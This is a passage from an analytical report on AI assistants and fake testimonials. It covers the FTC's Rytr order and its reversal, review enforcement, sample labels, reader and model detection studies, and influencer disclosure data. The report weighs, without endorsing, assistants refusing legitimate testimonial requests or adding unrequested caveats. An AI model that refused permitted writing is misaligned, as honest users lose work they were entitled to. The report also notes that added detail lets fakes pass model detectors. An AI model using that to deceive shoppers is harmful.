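Ferguson warned that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since people can use any of these to write a fake review. He cited the Supreme Court's decision on Sony's Betamax video recorder, which some owners used to copy television programmes unlawfully. The Court held that selling the recorder did not violate copyright law, because it was capable of substantial lawful use. Grokster, a file-sharing company, lost a later case because it had distributed its software to promote infringement.

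The pencil comparison misses part of what the complaint objected to. Unlike a pencil, Rytr's model supplied false facts as well as sentences, such as a roofer who has been a customer for two years, and a person who wanted help only with wording might not notice all of them. On the other hand, an invented fact in a private draft misleads no shopper, and Ferguson's point that somebody still has to publish it applies to language models as much as to pencils.

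Holyoak also thought the ban was too broad. She argued that the complaint was about subscribers who might misuse the tool, but the order removed it for everyone. She worried that other companies, which watch FTC settlements, might change their products to avoid similar cases. A developer that read the Rytr order cautiously could have made its assistant refuse all testimonials, including those from real customers.

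### When is a toolmaker liable?

The doctrine of means and instrumentalities goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing manufacturer that falsely labelled its products as wool. The shops knew the labels were false but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible for giving the shops a means of fraud.

By December 2025, Ferguson chaired the FTC, which adopted much of his reasoning. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* identifies at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable under this doctrine, and finds that the complaint against Rytr fit none of them.

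A supplier can be liable if it gives sellers misleading material that they use to deceive the public. In one older case, a supplier gave retailers a deceptive list price, which they repeated to consumers. The FTC found no allegation that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material, only that its customers might have used the tool to do so. That reading is debatable, because the unfairness charge did allege that Rytr "created false and deceptive written content for consumer reviews". But the complaint gave no example of that content reaching the public, which was the FTC's other reason for rejecting this basis for liability.

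Past cases about inherently deceptive products involved punch boards, which manufacturers made for shops to use in illegal lotteries. The FTC reasoned that a product with a legitimate use cannot be inherently deceptive, and wrote that the complaint itself acknowledged such a use, "creating an editable first draft of a review". But the paragraph it cites says only that Rytr generated genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little effort, and a later paragraph denies that the function had any significant legitimate use. The argument about first drafts is reasonable, but it came from the dissents, and the 2024 majority never conceded it.

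A supplier can also be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to break the law. The Waltham Watch Company licensed its trademark to a business that used it to mislead clock buyers. A court held Waltham liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing. The FTC said the figures on heavy users came closest to meeting this test, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that subscribers were using the reviews unlawfully or even publishing them.

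A more detailed complaint might have made a stronger case that Rytr knew or should have known about fraud. If its staff had seen one account generate 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month, the company would arguably have had reason to suspect it. Ferguson also found support for a knowledge requirement outside the Rytr case, pointing out that the FTC had recently removed a means-and-instrumentalities clause from its rule on impersonation after commenters warned that it would catch suppliers who didn't know what their customers were doing. The agency then proposed a replacement that required knowledge or reason to know.

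The FTC also rejected the unfairness charge. It found that the complaint lacked facts showing that Rytr had harmed consumers or was likely to, and that the majority had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence.

#### What the order does not decide

No court ruled on either decision, because Rytr settled in 2024 and agreed to the reversal in 2025. The FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan required a review of orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The legal reasoning may still be right, but no opposing party had a chance to challenge it.

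The decision is also narrow, since it concerns only whether one complaint showed a breach of section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Smith (2024), the legal director of Truth in Advertising, points out in *The Growing AI Conundrum* that the FTC brought the case before its review rule took effect. The order therefore leaves open whether a toolmaker could "write" or "create" a fake review under section 465.2 of that rule. Smith thought the dissenters' points were worth considering but did not justify abandoning the case.

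The order covers a toolmaker's liability. It doesn't settle what a developer's assistant ought to do, because companies can decline requests that would be lawful to fulfil. Ferguson's free-speech argument doesn't change this, because he was objecting to a government ban on a writing tool, and a developer that limits its own assistant is making a product decision.

A chat assistant also often receives more information than Rytr's form collected. A seller may say outright that the reviews will be posted under invented names. The order does not address whether such a message, which employees may never read, gives the developer knowledge of the plan. Still, anyone who accepts Ferguson's knowledge test has good reason to want the assistant to decline such a request. The two views differ mainly over requests whose purpose is unclear.

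### Relying on control at publication

If an assistant writes testimonials without conditions, shoppers depend on someone catching the fakes later. The FTC took a step toward catching them when it announced warning letters to ten companies on the same day as the Rytr reversal, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025).

In the FTC's published template, staff tell each company that they have "reason to believe" it has broken the review rule, though the agency has made no formal finding. The company has five business days to describe how it will comply. The template's example of misconduct is a company that rewarded employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family and obtained reviews from people who had never used its products, neither of which requires AI.

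*FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (Mon, 2025) reports that the allegations in the FTC's warning letters came from consumer complaints and from information the companies had provided. Enforcement of this kind usually starts after shoppers have seen the reviews, though it may still work well once it starts. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies*, the FTC says companies typically correct their practices after such letters. But the agency did not name the ten recipients, so outsiders cannot check whether those companies did.

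Enforcement was also small in scale. After the rule had been in force for 14 months, DLA Piper counted only one case in which the FTC had alleged a breach of it, against a company called Growth Cave. Ten letters and one case are little enforcement when 24 subscribers to a single writing tool had each generated over 10,000 reviews.

#### What the platforms remove

Platforms catch far more fake reviews. Trustpilot (2026) says it removed 7.8 million in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million reviews submitted. Automated systems removed 91% of them, and a team of more than 200 specialists dealt with the rest. In 2024 the company removed 4.5 million, or 7% of submissions.

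Trustpilot attributes the increase to growth and better detection. Growth can explain only a small part of it, because the 14% rise in submissions would have taken the 2024 figure to about 5.1 million. Better detection could account for the other 2.7 million, but so could a rise in the proportion of fakes, and the totals do not separate the two.

A removal total also doesn't measure how many fake reviews remain. Trustpilot says "we don't always catch everything". If it caught nine in ten fakes in 2025, it missed about 900,000, and if it caught half, it missed 7.8 million.

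Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, an undated investigation by the British consumer group, describes one such failure. A business with a Trustpilot warning for misleading behaviour still scored 4.9 out of 5 from 974 reviews, and 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed any other business. Trustpilot removed suspected fake reviews of the businesses in the investigation after Which? contacted it. One investigation can't establish how common this is, and Trustpilot may have improved its systems since.

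Amazon's figures are larger and less precise. The company blocked "hundreds of millions" of suspected fake reviews in 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Amazon Seizes 15 Million Counterfeit Products Globally In 2025* (2026). Amazon says its legal actions that year also shut down more than 100 websites that tried to facilitate fake reviews and scams. Outlook Business' *Amazon Goes After Fake Products, Seizes Millions in Global Crackdown* gives a figure of more than 40 for fake-review brokers and related websites. The larger number may include sites that ran other scams. None of these figures gives the proportion of fakes that Amazon missed.

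Platforms have evidence that an assistant lacks. The pattern that Which? found depends on the history of hundreds of accounts, and an assistant could not detect it from one request. Platforms can also remove fakes that people wrote by hand. Osborne describes sellers who openly recruit reviewers on sites such as Facebook and pay them with free products or commissions. A seller who can recruit reviewers this way may not need an assistant, which limits what any condition on the assistant's reply could achieve. But Osborne also reports that the people involved have developed sophisticated ways to evade detection, so platforms' filters are limited too.

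#### Testimonials escape the filters

The platform figures cover reviews, but the cleaning company's owner asked for testimonials. If the owner posts the false Karen M. quotation on the company's own home page, Trustpilot and Amazon don't screen it. It could stay there until somebody complains to a regulator and the regulator has time to act. Checks on published testimonials therefore come mostly from law enforcement, which had produced only those ten letters and one case in the first 14 months under the new rule.

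This removes one reason for leaving out conditions, though it doesn't prove that the assistant should add them. Even where filters work well, an assistant can add a label and a platform can still screen what people post. Supporters of writing without conditions also have to argue that the conditions prevent too little abuse to justify the trouble they cause.

### What each view implies for the four responses

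Neither side in the Rytr case discussed these responses, so their likely positions have to come from the reasons they gave.

People who think assistants should decline to write invented testimony consider a sample label inadequate, because the customer is still invented. Those who favor writing it without conditions would call the label unnecessary, because users know they asked for a draft and can add a label themselves if they need one.

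Placeholders should be easier for both sides to accept. They leave the facts blank, which answers the main complaint about Rytr, and they show the user what to supply, which suits Ferguson's idea of a draft that an honest customer completes. Holyoak's supporters might object that "[result]" wouldn't remind anyone to mention shedding. A question in the blank, such as "[any change in shedding?]", would keep most of the benefit of a reminder. Under the declining view, the assistant would also have to refuse if the user then asked it to invent the missing facts.

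On the declining view, the assistant would use a **disclosure prompt** only for real customers with a material connection. On the opposing view, whoever publishes the testimonial is responsible for disclosure. The assistant might mention disclosure when the user says a client got free cleans, but adding it to every reply would be a needless caveat.

The **feedback-request offer** fits the declining view best, because it gives the owner a way to get testimonials without inventing anyone. Supporters of unconditional writing would not object to the message as an extra, but they would regard it as a refusal if it replaced the five testimonials.

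### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is moral. A person who thinks it wrong to invent a customer's testimony for any commercial use will not be persuaded by evidence that labels work. For most other people, the choice depends on four questions that the Rytr case left unanswered:

- **Do labels and placeholders survive until publication?** If they usually do, the declining view loses its main objection to labelled samples. If users routinely remove them, a labelled sample is nearly as useful to a fraudulent seller as an unlabelled one.
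- **Do disclosure prompts change what people publish?** A prompt is worthwhile only if some owners who would have left out a free clean then mention it.
- **Do users accept the alternative?** An owner who receives a feedback request might send it to customers, insist on the invented testimonials or switch to another tool. The offer prevents a fake only if the owner does not go on to get one elsewhere.
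- **What do honest users lose?** The cost could be a few seconds spent deleting labels, or it could be a mock-up that fails to convince a client and a customer who gives up on writing a review.

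## Whether sample labels and placeholders reach publication

Nobody appears to have tracked labelled testimonials from an assistant's reply to a live website, so the evidence covers only parts of that process. A label or placeholder could protect shoppers in four ways. It can remind the user that the text isn't ready to publish, and it can take effort to remove. If a careless user leaves it in, readers can see that the testimonial isn't genuine. If it says "not a real customer", the user will find it harder to claim later that they thought the customer existed.

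The reminder matters mostly for designers who might publish filler by accident. Effort and exposure matter more for sellers who intend to deceive, and the lost excuse matters only if a regulator gets involved.

### Three ways to mark one testimonial

Suppose the assistant has written the testimonial from the invented Karen M. and can mark it in one of three ways.

| Design | What the user receives | What remains after the quickest edit |
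|---|---|---|
| Label above the text | "Sample testimonials, not from real customers", followed by "They've done our flat every Tuesday since March and I've never had to ask twice. Karen M., Leeds." | The finished quotation |
| Placeholder for the name | "They've done our flat every Tuesday since March and I've never had to ask twice. [Customer name], [town]." | The finished quotation, under any name the user likes |
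| Placeholders for the facts | "They cleaned [what was cleaned]. Afterwards, [result]. [Customer name], [town]." | A name under two sentences with no content |

A seller can copy the first version without its label, and needs to add only five names and five towns to the second. In both cases, the assistant has already written the account of what the cleaners did, which is the part that persuades a shopper.

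The name placeholder may also mislead an honest owner. If she has a client called Dana, she may replace "[Customer name]" with "Dana". Dana is real, but the testimonial doesn't match her experience, since her cleaners come on Fridays and she has had to ask twice. The assistant has in effect suggested that the owner attach a real name to an invented experience. Quotation marks make this worse. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which explain how the agency applies the general ban on deceptive advertising, give quotation marks as the example of how an advertiser represents that it is using someone's exact words.

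Fact placeholders leave the experience blank, so a seller has to supply the kind of details that Rytr's model invented for its subscribers. Typing "our kitchen" and "it was spotless" is easy for five reviews but would be tedious for thousands.

That advantage is lost if the assistant then fills in the blanks itself, and it also depends on where the blanks are. The template "[Company] transformed our [room], and I'd recommend them to anyone" has both of its claims outside the brackets, so a seller who types the company's name and "kitchen" has a complete fake testimonial. A better template puts every claim about what happened inside a blank.

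### Reminding people who mean no harm

Whether a label helps prevent the designer's accident depends on who sees it. The client, who may decide when the site goes live, sees only the page and not the chat. A label in the message above the quotations therefore reaches only the designer, who already knows they are filler, while a label or blank inside a quotation can remind both of them.

Designers have a reason to remove even those marks, because a client may find it easier to judge a page that looks finished. If the designer deletes "sample" for the presentation and forgets to restore it, the placeholder text can still be published by accident.

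A fact placeholder does little harm if everybody overlooks it before publication. Visitors who read "They cleaned [what was cleaned]" on a live home page will think the company is sloppy, but they won't believe that a customer wrote it. An unmarked sample testimonial from "Karen M." will deceive them if it goes live by mistake. How often filler testimonials go live is unknown, and so is the number of accidents that any of these marks would prevent.

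### Marks that careless posters left in

Some people who post machine-written reviews do not read them first. In April 2023 CNBC reported that reviews on Amazon seemed to come from chatbots such as ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Amazon Reviews Are Beginning to Spread* reports that the products included waist trainers, children's textbooks, car batteries and baby car-seat mirrors. One reviewer of maternity clothing posted "As an AI language model, I don't have a body" before discussing comfort in pregnancy. Business Insider's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT appear to be leaving product reviews on Amazon* (2023) reports that reviews of maternity shorts and car batteries opened with "As an AI language model".

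Sengupta (2023), in *Scammers are now using ChatGPT to write Amazon reviews*, concluded that the people who posted the reviews had copied the text without proofreading it. He also noted that the reviews gave five stars.

That phrase served as a warning to shoppers, though nobody designed it as one. It was in the review itself, usually at the start, and plainly contradicted the idea that a customer had written the review. If some posters overlooked it and published it, some would presumably do the same with "Sample text, not a real customer" inside a quotation. The Amazon cases give no reason to expect that a label above the quotations would also be published.

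The reviews were also already on the site when people noticed them, so Amazon's checks at the time had let them through, and anyone who bought a car battery before then may have relied on them.

The phrase is also weaker evidence of fraud than it looks, because it shows only that a chatbot helped with the wording. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports that some non-native English speakers use AI to get the language of their reviews right. Amazon and Trustpilot both told reporters that they would allow AI-assisted reviews. A woman who had bought and worn the maternity shorts could have pasted in the same phrase. To expose invented customers, an assistant should therefore label them as invented, because a label such as "written with AI" would cast suspicion on honest people who only wanted help with their English.

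#### Why leftovers do not give a removal rate

It is tempting to treat these cases as a measure of how often marks survive. Suppose posters received *N* reviews containing the phrase, published all of them, and removed the phrase from a share *r*. The number of reviews still showing it would be

$$L = N(1 - r)$$

If shoppers find 100 such reviews, *L* is 100. Posters might have received 200 and cleaned half of them, or received 10,000 and cleaned 99%. An outside observer can't tell which, because a cleaned review looks like any other. Counts of leftover chatbot phrases in academic papers, or anywhere else, have the same limitation.

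Even *L* is uncertain, because a platform may delete some of the reviews before anyone counts them, and a search for one phrase misses reviews with different leftover text. Tangermann, in *These Five Words Can Help You Tell If a Review Was Written*, rightly presents the phrase as a way to spot only some machine-written reviews. The cases show that leftover text is not always removed before publication, but they are compatible with almost any removal rate below 100%.

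A developer could get much closer to the answer, since it knows what its assistant wrote. It could take a sample of labelled testimonials, search the web for the same sentences a few months later, and record whether each label was still there. The search would miss testimonials that had been reworded, and the developer would have to protect users' privacy.

An experiment would be simpler. Researchers could pay freelancers to build small-business websites, give each freelancer one of the three designs, and check how often the marks survive ordinary work and appear on the finished pages. This would reveal little about fraud, because the freelancers would have nothing to gain from deceiving anyone.

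### Taking away the excuse

A label could matter legally because the American review rule has a "should have known" standard. FTC staff tell businesses to watch for red flags, such as a person who gives a testimonial and only then asks for the product, a large batch of paid-for reviews that appears too soon after purchase, or reviews that mention the wrong item.

The words "Sample text, not a real customer" are a much plainer warning than any of those. If a designer sends an owner a page with that label on every quotation, and the owner deletes the labels and launches the site, she would find it very hard to argue that she had no reason to doubt that Karen M. was a real customer. The label also helps the designer show that they didn't pass the text off as genuine. Without it, they could face the same liability as an advertising agency.

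The label adds less when the owner typed the request herself. She gave the assistant no real customers to quote, so she already knows that it made them up. But many assistants can search the web, and an owner might honestly suppose that the five testimonials came from her company's Google listing. A label would correct that mistake.

The threat is remote for a determined seller. The published page shows no trace of a deleted label, so an investigator would need the chat or the draft file to prove it existed. There was so little enforcement in the rule's first 14 months that few sellers are likely to expect an investigation. Losing one possible defence also seems unlikely to deter someone who is willing to invent customers.

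### What readers notice once the mark is gone

If a seller removes the mark, the shopper has only the words to judge by. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this.

They first analysed real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products to see how customers write. They then used their findings to instruct OpenAI's o1 model to write reviews of uneven length, with slang, about five mistakes in every ten reviews, and "elements of episodic memory or nostalgia to suggest genuine product use". The final set had 25 reviews from Amazon and 25 from the model.

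In the first of three studies, 288 British adults read 50 reviews alongside the product information and marked each one as real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They correctly marked 65.8% of the Amazon reviews as real but only 35.8% of the machine-written ones as fake. Participants who were more confident or more familiar with language models were no more accurate.

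In the second study, seven language models classified the same reviews three times each. Their accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%, and together they identified only 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 reached 50% by labelling every review real. The o1 model, which had written the fakes, identified about 1% of them.

The third study examined what made a review hard to judge. People were better at catching fakes with high star ratings, apparently because they distrusted glowing praise. But they also distrusted it in genuine reviews, and wrongly rejected more of those as the rating rose. Testimonials are nearly always glowing, so readers may be just as suspicious of a genuine one, like Dana's, as of an invented one, like Karen M.'s.

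The language models tended to classify longer, more detailed reviews as authentic. This helped them recognize real reviews but also led them to accept fakes, so a seller could probably get a fake review past such a model by asking the AI assistant for more detail.

#### How far the result carries

Meng and colleagues wrote their instructions to make the fakes look human, so text from a simple request for five testimonials might be easier to spot. The set was also small and came from one product category. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be better at writing fakes, detecting them, or both. Purpose-built detectors might still work. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which one performed well, but also research suggesting that detectors may fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

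Participants also judged only whether a person or a machine had written the words, whereas a shopper wants to know whether the described experience happened. A review that an honest customer wrote with an assistant would have counted as fake in this test, and one that a paid stranger wrote by hand would have counted as real. Some of the 25 Amazon reviews may even have been fraudulent. Meng and colleagues cite a British government estimate that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms is probably fake, and at that rate two or three of the "real" reviews would have been too. If readers can't reliably recognise machine-written text, though, they seem unlikely to do better at judging from the same words whether the experience happened.

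Platforms can check more than the text of a review. Amazon says its systems also consider reports of abuse and whether the seller has been buying advertisements. A visitor to the cleaning company's home page sees only a quotation and a name, perhaps with a photograph.

### If the label stays on the page

A sample label that stays on a published review is effective only if it changes what readers believe. The FTC has long dealt with a similar question in advertisements that use actors.

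The FTC does not treat obviously fictional dramatisations as endorsements, so they need no label. In its example, a commercial shows two unidentified shoppers in a supermarket talking about how clean a detergent gets their clothes. A quotation signed "Karen M., Leeds" on a company's website is different, because readers have good reason to think she is a customer.

Section 255.2(c) of the Guides covers advertisements that present people, openly or by implication, as "actual consumers". The advertiser should either use actual consumers in both the audio and video or clearly disclose that the people shown are not actual consumers of the product. In one example, a commercial appears to use a hidden camera to film people in a cafeteria giving their opinions of a breakfast cereal. If they are actors, the advertiser should disclose that.

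Disclosing that an actor is speaking does not make an invented testimonial true. Viewers who know this can still believe that a customer supplied the words. FTC staff accordingly treat actors and AI avatars the same way under the review rule, asking whether the underlying testimonial is fake or false. Using either could still be deceptive under the FTC Act, and staff refer businesses to section 255.2(c) for both. The cleaning company could therefore have an avatar speak Dana's truthful words if it made clear that the avatar was not Dana. The same notice under Karen M.'s quotation would not be enough, because nobody had the experience it describes.

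A sample label discloses more, since readers learn from it that there was no customer. It would still have to be what the FTC calls "clear and conspicuous", which means difficult to miss, easy to understand, unavoidable online and not contradicted by the rest of the message. A label in pale grey type below the quotation would probably fail. A readable label directly under "Karen M., Leeds" might also fail, because the name and town suggest that she exists.

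#### Do readers take any notice?

The best evidence on prominent notices beside testimonials comes from two experiments that the FTC commissioned. Both tested disclaimers about whether the results customers described were typical. The findings can only suggest how well a sample label would work, because the experiments didn't test whether readers understand that a customer is invented.

Hastak and Mazis (2003), in *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication*, recruited 200 dietary supplement users, most of them 60 or older, in seven American shopping malls. One group read only a letter promoting a supplement. The other five groups also received a booklet of 18 testimonials about breathing problems, low energy and pain. One of these five saw no disclaimer. The other four each saw a different disclaimer, printed in bold 14-point type in a box at the bottom of every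 page.

One of the strongest disclaimers began "These testimonials do not prove our product works". Of the people who saw it, 79% still thought the material claimed or implied a benefit for breathing, compared with 85% of those who saw no disclaimer, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both groups, 71% thought the supplement would help the breathing of at least half of the people who tried it. None of the four disclaimers significantly reduced either belief.

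Most people seem to have paid little attention to the disclaimer box. When asked what the booklet communicated, only one of the 132 people who had seen a disclaimer mentioned it. When asked directly whether there had been one, 27% to 48% of people, depending on the group, correctly recalled its point. The experiment had only about 35 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but it would probably have detected the effect of a disclaimer that worked on most readers.

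*Effects of Consumer Testimonials* (Hastak and Mazis, 2004) reports the second, much larger experiment, with 1,624 interviews about advertisements for a fictitious diet programme, cholesterol supplement and vending-machine business. Each diet advertisement carried five testimonials, from customers who had lost 24 to 36 pounds in one version and 48 to 72 in another. The disclaimers were in bold red type. The table shows how many people thought the advertisement suggested that new users could expect to lose at least as much as the least successful customer in it.

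| Disclaimer | At least 24 pounds (24–36 pound version) | At least 48 pounds (48–72 pound version) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 69% |
| "Results not typical" | 75% | 55% |
| Experiences of "a few people", similar results not likely | 76% | 48% |
| "The average WeightGuard user loses about 10 pounds in three months" | 38% | 15% |

The two general disclaimers reduced the figure for the more extreme claims but not for the more modest ones. Even for the extreme claims, about half of readers still took away the message the disclaimers were supposed to correct. "Results not typical" also did not significantly change the messages people took from the other two products' advertisements. Stating the average worked far better, apparently because it gave readers a number to use in place of the ones in the testimonials.

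A sample label is simpler than these disclaimers because readers only have to understand that Karen M. isn't real, not estimate how typical a result is. Some readers may find that easier, but they have to notice the label first, and most people in the first experiment could not recall the content of a boxed notice that appeared on every page. The advantage of the concrete disclaimer also suggests that "We made up this customer to show the layout" would work better than "Sample" or "For illustration only". Fact placeholders avoid the problem because they contain no persuasive story for a label to counteract.

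#### How the tests changed the Guides

The experiments helped to end a protection that advertisers had had since 1980. The FTC's Guides had allowed a business to publish a customer's unusually good result if it clearly disclosed that the result had limited application, and many advertisers relied on the phrase "Results not typical". The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009) removed this protection. An advertiser without evidence that a customer's result is representative should now disclose the result people can generally expect, and must have evidence for it.

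Industry groups objected that two studies of printed advertisements could not justify a policy for every medium. They also argued that many participants had understood the testimonials to promise typical results without believing them. The second experiment partly supports this second argument. Among people who saw the 48–72 pound advertisement without a disclaimer, 75% thought it suggested a loss of at least 40 pounds, but only 39% personally expected new users to lose that much. The general disclaimers did not significantly lower those personal expectations, so the scepticism seems to have come from the readers themselves.

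Some groups proposed larger disclaimers instead. The FTC replied that the disclaimers in the first experiment were already strongly worded and highly prominent. Yet even after subtracting the answers of people who had seen no testimonials, 44% to 71% of readers thought the supplement would help at least half of its users. One law firm submitted a telephone survey in which most people expected their own results to differ from those in a testimonial. The FTC gave the survey little weight, partly because it showed no one an actual advertisement.

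The FTC did not ban general disclaimers, and its current Guides still allow for an advertiser having reliable tests that show its disclaimer prevents deception. A developer could test its sample labels similarly, by showing people a web page with a testimonial from "Karen M." labelled as a sample, taking the page away, and asking whether she is a customer of the company.

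## Whether prompting for a disclosure such as "#ad" works

Suppose Dana, the cleaning company's real client, received three free cleans for her testimonial. A disclosure prompt helps only if the owner adds a line about the free cleans and puts it where readers will see it. Most of the evidence on both points is about social media influencers, who often fail to disclose paid posts even though they have been required to for years.

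### Three people who might add "#ad"

Suppose a local influencer gets her flat cleaned for free, likes the result and posts about it. Her followers will probably take the post for a spontaneous recommendation. If they notice an "#ad" label, they are no longer misled, because the rest of the post is true. FTC staff answer "Maybe" when asked whether a short hashtag is a clear enough disclosure. "#Ad" could work at the beginning of a text-only post but may be too easy to miss in a video. If the influencer never had her flat cleaned, the hashtag doesn't help her, because she has misrepresented her experience and could be liable under section 465.2.

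Suppose the owner's brother, a real customer of the cleaning company, reviews it on Google. Section 465.5 of the review rule covers insiders and their families. The owner may ask him for a review but should also ask him to disclose the relationship clearly and conspicuously. FTC staff would accept a disclosure in the first line of the review, but not one that readers have to click or hover over to see. The section also applies to the owner. An officer or manager who reviews the business without a clear disclosure breaks the rule, according to JD Supra's *How Marketers Must Comply with FTC Consumer Review Rule Prohibition on Insider*.

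A testimonial needs no disclosure if the audience can already see the connection, such as when the speaker is wearing the company's uniform. The exemption for general requests to purchasers also applies, so the business is not at fault if an employee who happens to be on the mailing list posts a review. A manager doesn't have to search every review for employees' relatives. But if the manager asked staff to get reviews from their families, and then notices that someone with an employee's surname has posted one without a disclosure, the manager should look into it.

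Many shoppers look only at the star rating, so they would miss even a clear disclosure by the brother. If the company has ten reviews averaging 3.8 stars and five relatives each add a five-star review, the average rises to 4.2. A shopper comparing averages wouldn't see the disclosures, even if all five relatives put them in the first line. FTC staff warn that a business could violate the FTC Act this way. An assistant that tells the brother only to mention the relationship gives him incomplete advice.

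In the last case, that of the invented Karen M., "#ad" would only add the false impression that the company had paid her.

#### Paying for stars

Disclosure does not make it legal to pay for positive reviews under Section 465.4. The ban covers reviews on the company's own site as well as on other platforms, and it applies even if the requirement that the review be positive is only implied. FTC staff give the example of offering a $5 coupon after the request "Tell us how much you loved your visit to John's Steakhouse".

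An assistant could easily write that sentence as ordinary marketing enthusiasm, and an owner who asked for a friendly message offering a discount for reviews might not see anything wrong with it. "Tell us how your clean went and get $5 off" avoids implying that the review must be favorable, and the assistant can then suggest that reviewers mention the discount. The wording of the offer matters more here than the reminder about disclosure. The business may expect most replies to be favorable, as long as it doesn't require them to be.

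### How often people disclose

The largest count, *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025), covers more than 100 million Twitter posts that mentioned any of 268 brands between 2014 and 2021. About 773,000 of them carried a disclosure such as "#ad" or "#sponsored".

Ads without a disclosure were difficult to find, so the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the language of disclosed ads, such as "use code", from ordinary chatter, such as "laugh out loud". It classed 76% of the remaining 97 million posts as unpaid.

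A classifier makes mistakes, so they corrected for its known error rates. On test posts it had recognised 91.8% of unpaid posts as unpaid and had mistaken 10.8% of ads for unpaid posts. If *p* is the true share of unpaid posts, then

$$0.760 = 0.918\,p + 0.108\,(1 - p)$$

and *p* comes to about 0.80. The other 20% or so are hidden ads. That is about 19 million posts, against 773,000 disclosed ones, so 96% of the ads had no disclosure.

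The correction depends heavily on the 91.8%. The researchers had picked the unpaid test posts partly for their chatty phrases, and the classifier might mistake more typical unpaid posts for ads more often. If it recognised only 80% of unpaid posts, the same equation would give about 5.6 million hidden ads, and the undisclosed share would be 88%. At 76%, the equation would give no hidden ads. To address this problem, Ershov and colleagues retrained the classifier on a random selection of posts without disclosures, which should make it undercount hidden ads, and still found that 82% of ads were undisclosed.

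In their survey of Twitter users, the researchers showed people disclosed ads with the hashtags removed, and 34% of respondents could not correctly identify them as sponsored.

#### Other counts

Authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked 576 influencers. ICPEN, an international network of consumer protection agencies, reproduced the European Commission's results in *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities finds that online influencers rarely disclose commercial content*. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's self-regulator, drew a random sample of influencers for *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025). It followed this with a smaller check of holiday and travel posts, *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026). In *Turning Trust to Transactions*, Sun, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined YouTube videos with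 affiliate links, which earn the creator a commission when a viewer buys something.

| Source | Sample | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ershov and colleagues | Twitter ads for 268 brands, 2014–2021 | About 4% of ads |
| ICPEN | 576 European influencers, results released February 2024 | 20% of influencers disclosed systematically |
| ASA, 2025 report | 769 ads by a random sample of UK influencers, 2024 | 57% of ads, adequately |
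| ASA, 2026 report | 276 UK travel ads, November 2025 | 20% of ads, adequately |
| Sun and colleagues | 139,900 English-language YouTube videos with affiliate links, 2015–2024 | 12% of videos clearly, another 19% possibly |

The European Commission found that 20% of influencers systematically disclosed their advertising. Reuters' *Most influencers fail to admit to advertising, EU study shows* (2024) reported that four out of five fail to disclose, but that group would include an influencer who labelled nine ads out of ten.

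Part of the gap between 4% and 57% comes from differences in method. The ASA's reviewers gave influencers the benefit of the doubt where earlier rulings offered no guidance, so 57% may be too high. They chose travel for the later check because it had done badly in the first. The Twitter data end in 2021, and disclosure may have improved since. Still, all of these counts fall well short of full disclosure, which leaves many omissions for a prompt to correct.

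The owner of a cleaning company may not behave like an influencer. The ASA's random sample included only influencers with at least 50,000 followers, and everyone in the table who failed to disclose was publishing to an audience for commercial reasons. A small-business owner who asks for a testimonial once a year is more likely to be unaware of the rule, and may have thought less about hiding anything.

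### Who doesn't know, and who doesn't want to say

How much a prompt can achieve depends on how many people omit a disclosure because they don't know they should make one, and how many because they don't want to. The disclosure figures give some clues but can't cleanly separate the two groups.

Some people clearly try to disclose but do it inadequately. In the YouTube data, 15% of the affiliate videos had a notice such as "affiliate link" that never explained that the creator earns money from the link. The ASA found that about a fifth of the ads it failed had labels it doesn't accept, such as "gifted" or "prtrip". In a manual check of 15 TikTok influencers and about 50 videos, *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) found creators who wrote a hashtag but never switched on TikTok's disclosure label. Others switched it on but chose the category for promoting their own business when they were advertising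 somebody else's.

These people would probably welcome better wording. Even specialists find the rules hard to apply. Sun and colleagues say they had to study enforcement records and policy documents to work out what the FTC required. The FTC wondered in a 2017 blog post "whether some influencers are aware of truth-in-advertising standards" (quoted by the American law firm Loeb & Loeb, 2017).

But most undisclosed ads have no label at all. In the ASA's 2025 report, this was true of 82% of the ads that failed, and in the travel check it was true of 69% of all the ads. A missing label could mean that the influencer didn't know one was needed, forgot it or chose to leave it out.

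Sun and colleagues found that, since 2018, channels with more than a million subscribers have failed to comply in 75% of their affiliate videos, compared with 61% for channels below 100,000. Large channels are presumably better informed, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their worse record. The researchers suggest that popular creators may keep quiet because they fear a backlash from their audience. I would give this little weight in deciding who needs a prompt, since the overall correlation between size and compliance was very weak, and the ASA found no significant difference by follower count.

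### Whether reminders change what people post

No published experiment appears to have tested disclosure reminders by sending them to a random subset of influencers. The closest evidence is what happened after regulators wrote to people.

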